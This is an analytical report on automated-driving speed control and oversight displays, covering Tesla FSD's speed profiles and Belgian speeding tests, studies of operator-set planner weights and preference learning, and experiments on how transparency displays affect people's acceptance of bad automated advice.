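| Chill | Drives in slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes | A couple of mph over the limit |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic | 5 to 10 mph over; about 70 mph in a 65 mph zone |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often | 75 mph in a 65 mph zone |
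| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes | Not tried |

Sloth is the only profile whose definition mentions the speed limit. According to the manual, the car takes account of posted limits, the speed of other vehicles, navigation data and historical data from other Teslas, along with the profile, when it sets its speed. A driver cannot see how much each factor affects the speed.

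Each profile also sets speed and lane changing together, so a driver who is happy to do 70 mph but dislikes frequent lane changes has no suitable setting. Sloth is the default, but if the driver picks another profile, the car keeps it for the next trip. A parent who chose Hurry for an empty motorway on Sunday will start Monday's school run in Hurry unless they remember to change it.

In one of Magid's tests, the car was set to Standard and passed a school at 30 mph during school hours while its screen showed the correct limit of 20 mph. He had checked that no children were around. A single pass is little evidence of how often this happens, but the car had the right limit and exceeded it anyway, which is one of the explanations NHTSA would have to consider for the robotaxis in the school-zone petition.

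A profile's name can also change meaning after an update, so a driver who has learned what Standard does on a particular road may have to learn it again. The news site Teslarati found wide gaps between neighbouring profiles in version 14.2.1, and quoted a tester whose car braked abruptly when he switched from Mad Max to Hurry. Some owners have complained that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the limit, according to an August 2026 report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*.

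### When the speed offset disappeared

Reports disagree about when Tesla removed the offset. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026. But Ali's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* reproduces the release notes for the first version 14 software, which Tesla began sending to cars on 7 October 2025. According to those notes, the scroll wheel now adjusts the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection", and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Ali counted four profiles at that point, and Tesla had added Mad Max by the version Magid tested.

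October 2025 is therefore the right date for the scroll wheel. The July date may come from a complaint about the missing control that Electrek (2026) published on 20 July. Tesla may also have kept a maximum speed setting for a while. On a Cybertruck owners' forum, a user called browncowboy claimed that version 14 would still obey a maximum speed of 50 mph or higher. Nobody has confirmed this, and a setting that can't go below 50 mph would be useless in town.

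The change did not reach every market. The Tesla that a Belgian group tested in July 2026 ran version 14.2.2.6 and still had a speed offset in its settings.

### "An anti pattern"

Tesla deliberately removed the control for maximum speed. In October 2024, Phil Duan, a Tesla software engineer, called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control" in a post that Magid quotes. He argued that the user should specify only a destination and a driving style, and that the car should work out the speed. After the removal, he wrote that Tesla had deleted maximum speed because it was still too complicated.

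On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, ruled out bringing back maximum-speed control. In a post that Teslarati reproduced, he called it "an anti pattern", a software engineering term for a popular solution that tends to make things worse. He said Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences better.

The post gives no reasons, but there are some. A car capped at 110 km/h that overtakes a lorry doing 105 has to gain about 60 m on it to get past and back into its lane. That takes 43 seconds, compared with 14 seconds at 120 km/h. The slower pass keeps the car beside the lorry for longer and holds up everyone behind. A cap that a driver set on one road can also be wrong for the next, and a driver who keeps adjusting it may pay less attention to traffic.

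Owners replied that without a cap they have to disengage the system to correct its speed, and that they still pay the fines if they don't. Changing profile is sometimes enough. But if Standard drives at 35 mph on a wet side street and Chill at 32, a driver who wants 25 can only try Sloth, whose speed the car also chooses, or drive by hand. According to Tesla's manual, pressing the brake cancels the system altogether. The Electrek writer, who had received a speeding ticket, described the old offset as a way for drivers to apply knowledge of a street that the car lacks. The writer now uses FSD on the highway and drives side streets by hand, and argues that if Tesla wants drivers to be accountable for speed, it should let them set it.

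On some roads, automated vehicles choose the wrong speed often enough to make correcting it a real burden. In a 100-day road test, University of Queensland (2026) researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time where a speed limit applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. The car once followed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it did not apply.

Drivers remain legally responsible while driver assistance is on. In August 2026 police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that the man at the wheel told police he had not been driving because Autopilot was on, and that they answered that driver assistance "does not replace the driver". European authorities take the same position. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that gave FSD its provisional European approval, describes it as a driver-controlled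 assistance system and holds the driver responsible.

Elluswamy's view makes more sense for a driverless car, whose operator is responsible for its speed. In a supervised car, the driver pays any speeding fine but has lost the most precise way to avoid one, which was to cap the car's speed. Tesla could keep the cap and still learn drivers' preferences, because the software could choose any speed below it. The overtaking problem would remain, but the driver could decide whether to raise the cap to avoid spending 29 seconds beside a lorry.

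American owners mainly want FSD's speed offset back so that they can control the speed, while European critics object to it because it can raise the speed above the limit. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports that the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, considers the offset a breach of UN and EU rules and also objects to a second setting, contextual maximum speed. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system exceed posted limits, according to New Mobility News' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026). A control that only lowered the speed from the posted limit would meet the European objection and give American owners much of what they want, although some owners also used the offset to keep up with fast traffic.

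### A road test in Brussels

The Belgian group was Johanna.be, a non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. It sent its report to the Dutch and Flemish authorities on 7 September 2026 and published its findings on 24 September. Its *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises them. The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km. The tests ran from 5 p.m. on 20 July to 10 a.m. on 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*.

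The testers chose the settings that should have best kept the car within the speed limit in ordinary use. They selected the Standard profile, set the speed offset to zero and switched off contextual maximum speed. Auto.cz's Czech article *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes the method most fully. The car made 59 passes over 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit, in dry weather. The group also tested 12 home zones, which are residential streets with a 20 km/h limit, and six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists.

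| Type of street | Number tested | Car exceeded the limit | Average of the highest speeds where it did | Limit shown to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | Wrong on about 90% |
| Home zones, 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | about 26 km/h | Too high in two thirds |
| Cycle streets, 30 km/h | 6 | No count given | No figure given | Wrong in all six |

Johanna.be got the 44 km/h figure by averaging the highest speeds it recorded on each stretch, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*. The car may therefore have held 44 km/h for only a few seconds. Johanna.be's summary nevertheless calls the figure an average speed, and Landymore (2026) repeats this in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*.

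That is still a large excess. With a 1-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a car stops from 30 km/h in 13.3 m and from 44 km/h in 22.9 m. If a child stepped out 13.3 m ahead, the slower car would just stop in time, but the faster one would hit the child at about 42 km/h. The faster car would save 19 seconds over 500 m.

In many cases, the car sped because it applied the wrong limit. The screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign that the car had just read, then went back to showing 50 km/h as the limit in force, and the car chose its speed accordingly. The offset of zero worked as designed, but on the wrong limit. This matters when choosing a control, because a fixed cap of 30 km/h would have held the car back. Better handling of zone signs, which apply until another sign ends the zone, would have done the same. The mistake is odd for Brussels, where 30 km/h is the general rule and 50 km/h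 the exception, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*.

The testers also drove a Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition over the same stretches, and it read every sign correctly, according to the Dutch site Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, so unclear signs don't explain the Tesla's speeding either. Traffic doesn't explain it, because on clearly marked stretches with a free road ahead the Tesla exceeded the limit 59% of the time and its highest speeds averaged nearly 46 km/h.

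On the cycle streets, the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. Elsewhere, it was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. A single number for how careful a car is would not reflect both behaviors.

The percentages may not hold for FSD on other streets. Even if the 29 stretches were a random sample, the true share of such streets where the car speeds could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%, and Johanna.be did not choose them at random. It also judged each stretch by the car's highest speed, even when the car drove it several times, so the share of individual passes with speeding may be lower. As a campaign group, Johanna.be may not be impartial, but it published video and the settings it used, and a regulator with one car could repeat the test in a few days.

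Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the findings. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the company had argued in a study earlier in September that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Matching the traffic is a poor defence on a 30 km/h street where most drivers do 45. The Flemish transport ministry, which had authorised FSD in Belgium, answered that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". An EU-wide vote on the system, planned for 6 October, had not taken place by 10 November, according to Woodard.

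### Letting people set the weights

Profiles and caps don't change the planner's formula. An operator who could change the formula's weights might get closer to what they want, and could adjust the weights as priorities change. In the best-known test of this idea, one person supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched an area and tracked targets in a simulated military mission.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) described it in *Operator Object Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Thirty people took part. The planner assigned tasks to the vehicles and proposed schedules, and the researchers compared three versions of it:

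- one with fixed weights, which the operator could not change
- one where the operator picked a single goal for the planner to pursue, such as covering more ground or saving fuel
- one where the operator picked any combination of goals, and the planner weighted them equally

Each operator ran two missions. In one, the rules of engagement changed partway through, so the operator had a reason to change the planner's goals.

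The freedom to set goals did not significantly improve mission performance or reduce workload compared with the fixed weights, but operators who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also had better awareness of the situation and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the planner's settings less often than people who could pick only one goal. Clare's master's thesis at MIT, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), reports that the single-goal version helped operators with the goal they had picked, such as finding new targets, but that some of them then broke the rules of engagement, for instance by destroying a target without permission.

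Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in performance. The operators also chose only which goals counted and never set weights such as 0.7 for time and 0.3 for risk, so the experiment does not show whether people can handle numerical weights. They were also in no physical danger. The single-goal result still has a clear parallel on the road. A passenger who could tell a car to minimise only time would get a fast trip, but with risks they did not expect or want, unless the car had a cap on risk that the passenger could not remove.

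How often people may change the plan also matters. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Cummings, Clare and Hart varied how often the software prompted operators to consider a new plan. Frequent replanning raised operators' workload and made the vehicles perform worse overall. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned at their own fast pace did particularly badly. A car that prompted its driver to reconsider the trade-off between speed and risk at every junction would probably have the same problem, and the driver would also be looking away from traffic.

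Drivers would also find the scale hard to use, because doubling the weight on risk slows the car much less than they might expect. A designer could instead show the consequences of each setting, such as "2 minutes longer, 40% less risk". Drivers could choose between these much more easily, provided the car's risk estimates were reliable.

### Whether people want the car to drive as they do

If people cannot easily state their preferences, software could copy the way they drive. This assumes that people want to ride in a car that drives as they do. Basu, Dragan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants first drove in a simulator, then returned later to ride as passengers through drives in several styles, including their own.

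Participants in one small study tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. A car that learned from their recorded driving would therefore have driven faster and closer to other vehicles than they liked. Their preferences varied with the situation, so no single style would have suited any of them everywhere.

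Later simulator work broadly supports the preference for gentle driving. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 24 people experience three styles on simulated British roads. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning model. Participants found both human styles more comfortable and more natural than the model's. They also found the defensive style more comfortable than the aggressive one, especially on difficult roads. Participants who enjoy risk found the aggressive style more natural than others did.

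Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018), in *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving*, tested 20 younger and 20 older drivers. The younger drivers were more comfortable when the automated car's driving style was close to their own, while the older drivers, whose own driving had slowed with age, preferred unfamiliar styles that tended to be faster.

A person's own driving is therefore an unreliable guide to how they want to be driven, and the error can go in either direction. It is still a sensible starting point, but the person should be able to correct it. These were also simulator studies, where close passes aren't dangerous and speeding has no legal penalty. People may want more caution in a real car, or may lose patience with a cautious car after a month of commuting.

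### Learning from a passenger's reactions

Software can learn a person's preferences from their reactions as a passenger instead of copying how they drive. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Cornell University. Its passengers are simulated, so the results show whether the method can learn a preference, but not what real people prefer.

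At each step the planner looks 10 seconds ahead and minimises a sum of costs:

$0.5\,(w_v J_v + w_M J_M + w_a J_a) + 0.5\,J_{TTC}$

$J_v$ penalizes driving slower than the top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), $J_M$ penalizes motion sickness, and $J_a$ penalizes hard acceleration, braking and cornering. The three weights $w$ add up to 1 and start out equal. $J_{TTC}$ penalizes collision risk, which the planner measures by time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they kept their current speeds and directions. This penalty is zero at 5 seconds or more and rises steeply below that.

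The system learns by comparing pairs of rides. It assumes that the passenger preferred whichever ride had the higher average emotion score, which in a real car might come from a camera watching the passenger's face. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the weighted costs of two rides, the model gives the probability that the passenger prefers ride A as

$P(A) = \frac{e^{-c_A}}{e^{-c_A} + e^{-c_B}}$

If option A has a cost of 3 and the other option a cost of 4, the passenger should prefer A 73% of the time. The software searches for weights that make the observed preferences likely, and updates them after every eight rides. Each simulated passenger took 256 rides of up to a minute on a straight three-lane highway, or at most about 4.3 hours in total.

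Mo and colleagues invented three passengers and considered each one with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice cares only about speed. Bob trades speed off against acceleration and sickness. Zoey likes speed until her sickness passes a threshold, and then hates the ride. Average emotion scores improved in seven of the nine cases. When Alice had low susceptibility, her average speed rose from 62 to 68 km/h.

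For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, the average improvement came from only one of the four test rides. The system did worse for Zoey with high susceptibility. On one of the four rides, her sickness went just over the threshold for nearly 8 seconds, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33. A sharp limit like hers needs a cap because a weighted sum cannot represent it.

The learned weights are also hard to interpret. Bob's emotion score falls sharply when he feels sick, yet in the high-susceptibility case the system gave sickness a weight of only 0.03, compared with 0.42 for acceleration. Hard acceleration causes sickness, so acceleration alone could account for his reactions. An overseer who read those weights would wrongly conclude that Bob hardly minds being sick.

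The researchers fixed the weight on collision risk so that passengers could not change it, but the trade-off between speed and risk still shifted because the weight on speed changed. The effective weight on speed started at 0.17, against 0.5 for risk, and rose to 0.49 for Alice with medium susceptibility. The same gain in speed could then offset about three times as much collision risk, as the planner scores it. To prevent passengers from increasing risk to gain speed, a designer would need to limit risk itself or make the weight on risk rise with the weight on speed.

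The system has a separate safety supervisor that checks the next 1.5 seconds and changes the command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. It stepped in on 1.6% of control steps during learning, and there were no collisions in 3,492 rides. The system would still need work before carrying people, because on 106 steps the vehicle exceeded its own limits on motion, mostly when the planner failed to find a solution and fell back on a simple default. In the worst case, sideways acceleration reached 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit and well beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver.

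Elluswamy's plan to learn "implied preferences" would face harder problems with real drivers. A driver who brakes may dislike the speed in general or may have seen a dog, and one who does nothing may be content or may be looking at a phone. Software that counts every minute without intervention as approval will learn to go faster from the people who watch the road least. Mo and colleagues also assume that a passenger's preferences stay the same throughout. A passenger who urges the car on when late on Monday has not asked for the same driving on Tuesday, so the car would need to show what it had learned and let them undo it.

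## What displays tell the person overseeing

Showing people what a car has learned about them would help them correct it between trips. During a trip, they instead need to know what the vehicle has detected, what it will do next and why, how uncertain its assessments are, and how a different speed or route would change the travel time and risk. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a system shows of its intentions, reasons and uncertainty.

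*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of transparency with three levels: what an automated system is trying to do, why, and what is likely to happen, including how uncertain that is. The model has no separate level for alternatives, although it is hard to judge a trade-off between speed and risk after seeing only one option.

### What the vehicle has detected

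The simplest displays are dashboard icons. On the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the automated steering was on but no longer working properly. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) points out that a driver who is watching the road will notice such a subtle change only by chance. Without an accompanying sound, the first sign of trouble may be the car drifting out of its lane.

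Tesla's Model S display of the same period showed far more, including the lanes, the type of road marking, the cars alongside and even the car beyond the one in front. Carsten and Martens thought it better suited to building trust than to getting a driver ready to intervene. It shows what the car has detected, so the driver has to work out what is missing. A driver who sees a cyclist would have to look down at the screen to find out whether the car has missed her, and would do better to keep watching her and be ready to brake.

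A displayed speed limit is easier to check, because the driver can compare it with the sign beside the road. In the Belgian test of Tesla's FSD in July 2026, the limit on the screen was wrong on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, so an attentive driver had some warning that the car might speed. But a car can also speed when the displayed limit is correct. When Larry Magid's Tesla passed a school at 30 mph, its screen showed the correct limit of 20 and gave no hint that the car would exceed it.

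### The path drawn on the road

An intended-path display draws the vehicle's planned path for the next few seconds over the driver's view of the road, usually through a head-up display, which projects graphics onto the windscreen. It is meant mainly for silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and so gives no warning. If the software has not detected a pedestrian, for example, its planned path may run straight through her, and a driver who can see both the pedestrian and the path can spot the mistake.

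In an online experiment published in 2023, researchers in Australia tested the idea with 394 licensed drivers aged 17 to 85. Each driver judged six photographs of traffic with a coloured path drawn on the road. Green meant the car would keep its speed or accelerate, yellow that it would cruise, and red that it would brake. In some photographs the path showed a safe manoeuvre, and in others an unsafe one that the car had not recognised as unsafe. Some photographs also had blue boxes around the road users and signs that the car had detected. The drivers had to decide, under time pressure, whether a human needed to step in.

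Participants answered correctly 87% of the time, over 3,151 answers. (This total may include the two practice photographs, since six photographs each would give only 2,364 answers and eight would give 3,152.) They took 4.8 seconds on average when the path was unsafe and 6.0 seconds when it was safe, including the time to click a button, and they made more mistakes when it was unsafe. Their average trust in the car was 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it was unsafe. The blue boxes had no significant effect on speed, accuracy or trust. The same boxes appeared in the safe and unsafe versions of each scene, so they gave no clue to the right answer, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would help a driver notice somebody the car had missed.

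Drivers could evidently read the path, but how much it helped them is less clear. Every driver saw one, so we don't know how many failures they would have spotted without it, and guessing would have got half the answers right. The researchers described the car as conditionally automated, but watching for unannounced failures is a Level 2 driver's job. A moving car also leaves less time. At 50 km/h, it travels 66 m in 4.8 seconds, more than twice its stopping distance.

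Failures were also far more common in the photographs than they are on the road. If one situation in 1,000 needs a human, and a driver wrongly steps in on 5% of the others, there will be about 50 unnecessary interventions for every necessary one. A driver who braked unnecessarily that often would probably stop paying attention to the path.

The colours help little with the choice between 50 and 60 km/h. They show whether the car is about to change speed, and a car holding a steady 60 fits the descriptions of both green and yellow.

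### Messages that give a reason

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, used a driving simulator to compare spoken messages from a car that braked by itself. Some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. The "what" message alone led to poor driving. Drivers liked the "why" message best and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A carmaker that chose messages by customer preference would therefore not have chosen the safest option.

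The "what" message probably did so badly because a driver can already feel the car braking. "Obstacle ahead" adds information about where to look.

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviews a study in which people largely agreed that they wanted an explanation after a near-crash or emergency, but wanted one less for ordinary driving. Another study in the review compared several kinds of explanation and found that "why not" explanations, which explain why the car did not do something, helped people's understanding most.

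The stopped van from the section on planners shows why the alternative matters. With a moderate weight on risk, passing at 20 km/h cost 8, against 10 for passing at 40 km/h and 20.2 for waiting. To find the reason for the choice, an engineer can remove one term from the formula at a time and see whether the choice changes:

- Without risk, passing at 40 km/h costs 4 and passing at 20 km/h costs 6, so the car would go faster.
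- Without travel time, waiting costs 0.2 and passing slowly costs 2, so the car would wait.
- Without discomfort, passing slowly still costs least, so discomfort made no difference.

The car passed at 20 km/h rather than faster to reduce risk, and it passed rather than waited to save time. A message that gave "safety" as the reason for passing at 20 km/h would correctly explain to the passenger why the car did not pass faster, but it would mislead her if she wondered why the car did not wait, because waiting was even safer.

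### Bad advice in a convoy

The most detailed evidence on showing reasons comes from two experiments, with 60 people each, by Wright and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. Whenever a possible hazard such as dense fog or heavy traffic came up on the planned route, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which participants could accept or reject.

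Each participant ran three missions of about half an hour and received 18 recommendations, 6 of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones, for example that a hazard had cleared and the original route was safe again. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and participants had to pick out this information while scanning camera feeds for threats and answering the commander's questions.

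In each experiment, twenty people received only the recommendation, twenty also received the reason for it, and twenty received the reason and the age of the underlying information in hours. The map marked hazards only on the planned route in the first experiment, and on both the planned route and the detour in the second. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons in the second experiment, listing each hazard and how much it had counted toward the recommendation.

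| Bad recommendations accepted, out of 6 | Recommendation only | With a reason | With a reason and the information's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: hazards marked on the planned route | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Experiment 2: hazards marked on both routes | 1.00 (17%) | 0.90 (15%) | 1.50 (25%) |

In the first experiment, people accepted about two thirds fewer bad recommendations when they were given a reason, probably because they could check the reason against the commander's messages. For example, someone who read that a detour was because of fog could reject the detour if they remembered the commander reporting that the fog had lifted. Of the eight people who accepted all six bad recommendations, six had received no reasons.

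Adding the information's age undid most of that improvement. Older information is more likely to be wrong, but a four-hour-old report of a blocked road may still be correct, and the participants had no rule for how far to discount it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analyzed eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* and concluded that people given no reasons were probably complacent, accepting advice without checking it, while people given the most information were more likely to be overwhelmed by it.

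The participants' own ratings do not fit that account very well. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the people who saw the information's age reported the least frustration and time pressure on average, so they may not have felt overwhelmed. They may instead have been more willing to go along with a message with a time on it because it looked better researched.

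The group that trusted RoboLeader least caught the most bad advice. On a scale from 12 to 84, people's average trust rating was 58.6 with no reasons, 54.4 with reasons, and 61.6 with reasons and ages. Only the difference between the last two figures was statistically significant. A designer who had measured only trust would have chosen the third display, although people using it accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations as people using the second.

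The differences between the three groups in the second experiment were small enough to be chance. But the average in the first column of the table fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second, although nobody in that column received any reasons. The main change for them was that they could see the hazards on both routes. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because different people took part in each, but it suggests that showing people the alternative can help as much as explaining the recommendation.

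They also took longer. People without reasons needed 7.5 seconds on average to reject a bad recommendation in the first experiment, and 10.8 in the second. The simulation paused while they decided, but real traffic would keep moving, so this kind of display is better suited to choosing a route than to deciding whether to brake.

Two features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to cars. In the first experiment, the researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting it was sensible for anyone in doubt. RoboLeader was also wrong a third of the time, so participants had good reason to check it. People who supervise a car that is right 999 times out of 1,000 have much less reason to read its explanations.

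Other experiments on military robots had mixed results. DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, reviewed several experiments that varied transparency, including some by Wright's team, and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally helped. The US Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a later simulation where people watched a robot accompany a group of soldiers. The robot sometimes misread the situation and acted wrongly. It always showed what it was doing, but the amount of other information it gave varied. Judging by the title, the robot's mistakes may have mattered more to people than its reasons did.

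### How sure the vehicle is

A car can also show how likely it is to handle the situation it is in. In three driving-simulator experiments, this helped people take over, but its effect on trust differed between experiments.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed one group of drivers a symbol whenever the automation was uncertain and another group no symbol. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They were also more aware that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more than the other group did.

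*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowfall. About half saw a continuous reading of how well the car could drive itself in those conditions. They took over faster when they had to, trusted the car less, and spent more time looking away from the road than the drivers without the reading. Looking away more is reasonable if the reading is reliable, but otherwise it is dangerous, because a driver who looks up only when the reading falls is relying on the car to monitor itself.

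Alexander Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. With this display, drivers took over more safely and looked at the road more when uncertainty was high. But it also raised their workload and interfered with the visual task they had been given. A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), found that transparency tended to improve performance without adding workload. The heartbeat may have been an exception because drivers had to keep looking at it while doing another visual task.

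In these experiments, better takeovers came with higher trust in one case and lower trust in another, so people's trust ratings cannot replace a test of whether they intervene when they should.

A percentage is harder to use than it looks. Suppose the chance that the car will fail is $p$, a missed intervention costs $c_m$ and an unnecessary one costs $c_u$. If the driver can handle the situation safely, stepping in is worthwhile when

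$p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_u$, which gives $p > \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_m}$

If a missed intervention is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the driver should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. A reading of "95% sure" means a 5% chance of failure, so the driver should take over at once, though most people would find the reading reassuring. The driver also needs to know whether the percentage covers one manoeuvre or the whole trip. If each manoeuvre has a 99% chance of success and a trip involves 100 of them, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, assuming failures are independent. If the display instead showed an instruction to put their hands on the wheel, the driver would not have to do these calculations.

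An uncertainty display cannot show uncertainty that the car has not calculated. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it may calculate a 99% probability that the road is clear. Carsten and Martens made a similar objection to a proposed "health bar" for automated cars. They noted that cars often showed that they had detected the lane markings and then drove out of the lane anyway. Displaying the car's intended path can expose such a failure, because the driver can compare the path with the road ahead. An uncertainty display works best for problems that the car can detect, such as snow on the road markings.

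### What the other choice would cost

Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, built and tested two displays for soldiers who direct an unmanned combat vehicle. The first, the Transparent Route Planner, draws the vehicle's whole planned route. The existing software drew only a line from the vehicle to its destination, even if it ran through buildings, so the crew had to guess how the vehicle would get around them.

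Ten civilian staff of the laboratory drew the route they expected the vehicle to follow, and the researchers measured the area between that line and the real route. The area averaged about 6 hectares with the old software and about 1 hectare with the new display. But the new display had just shown them the real route, so they only had to copy it. The result shows that people could read the route on the new display, but not whether the display would help them spot a bad one.

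The second, the Comparator Display, is closer to what someone weighing speed against risk would need. It has a column for each thing the crew cares about, such as fuel, radio signal and avoiding possible roadside bombs. A coloured symbol in each column marks how well each route does, with better routes higher up. The height comes from this formula, where $x$ is a route's cost, such as its fuel use, and $x_{\min}$ is the lowest cost among the routes:

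$f(x) = \left(2 - \frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right) + \left|\min\left(2 - \frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)\right|$

The second part is the same for every route, so it raises every score in the column by the same amount. Of the two routes in the section on planners, one takes 12 minutes with 6 units of risk and the other takes 15 minutes with 3. The quicker route scores 1.75 for time and the slower one 1.5, while for risk they score 0 and 1. The gap between the symbols is four times as large for risk as for time, because the slower route takes 25% longer while the quicker one is 100% riskier.

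A crew can read a display of relative risk at a glance, but it doesn't show how large the risk was before the change. A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion looks the same as a rise from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. A passenger might well accept the first to save 3 minutes, but would be unwise to accept the second. A car that used this display would also need to show the actual risk, at least roughly.

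The ten participants in the test saw one route at a time and had to work out whether the vehicle had given priority to ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats or all three when planning it. This is a narrower task than choosing a route. Scores improved by about 16% on average with the display, and nine of the ten participants did better. However, they all went through 44 examples without the display and then the same 44 with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also found the vertical scale hard to understand, so the designers changed it to the formula above. Nobody had tested the new version when the report came out.

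### A display for 50 or 60 km/h

The same idea can be applied to the choice between 50 and 60 km/h. Suppose a driver is choosing a speed for a 10 km road with one sharp bend, where parked vans and a wall limit the view to 40 m. It has been raining, and the car is 90% sure that the road has dried. On a dry road it can brake at 7 m/s² and on a wet one at 4 m/s², and the driver would take 1 second to react. A display for this choice could look like this:

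| | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 10 km | 12 minutes | 10 minutes at best |
| Stopping distance if the road is dry | 28 m | 37 m |
| Stopping distance if the road is wet | 38 m | 51 m |
| Can the car stop within its view at the bend? | Yes, wet or dry | Only if dry (90% sure) |

The first two rows repeat the trade-off in the opening example, 2 minutes against about 9 m of extra stopping distance. Most drivers would probably find that hard to judge without knowing how much room they have. The last row shows this, which also makes the confidence figure useful. The car could stop in time from 50 km/h even if it is wrong about the road, but from 60 km/h only if it is right. At 60 km/h, if the road is wet after all and someone is standing 40 m ahead, the car will hit them at about 34 km/h.

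The table still makes the faster speed look better than it is, because it compares the time saved on the whole trip with a risk that is concentrated at the bend. If the car took 200 m around the bend at 50 km/h and drove the rest at 60, it would lose only 2.4 seconds. That is a much better choice, but a display that offers only two speeds for the entire road doesn't show it. The display should therefore give the time lost and the risk of each option for the stretch of road where the risk arises.

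A driver could study such a table before setting off, but reading it while driving would be dangerous. A designer could instead display a line across the intended path at the car's stopping distance. At 60 km/h on a wet road, the line would lie 51 m ahead. If it disappeared behind the wall at the bend, the car would be going too fast to stop within the stretch of road in view, and the driver could see this without reading any numbers. The line's position would depend on the car's estimates of its brakes and the road, so the calculation should use the worse surface when the estimate is uncertain. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with drivers, and a test would have to count correct and unnecessary interventions as well as ask whether people liked the display.

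### What displays cost the driver

Every display takes attention from something else. During a 2-second glance at a screen, a car travels 33 m at 60 km/h and 28 m at 50 km/h, which is its whole stopping distance from 50 km/h on a dry road. Carsten and Martens note that a head-up display reduces the time drivers spend looking away from the road. Reading a message on the windscreen still takes thought, though, and a thick coloured path or a cluster of boxes may cover what the driver needs to see. A car that boxed every road user might draw thirty boxes on a busy shopping street.

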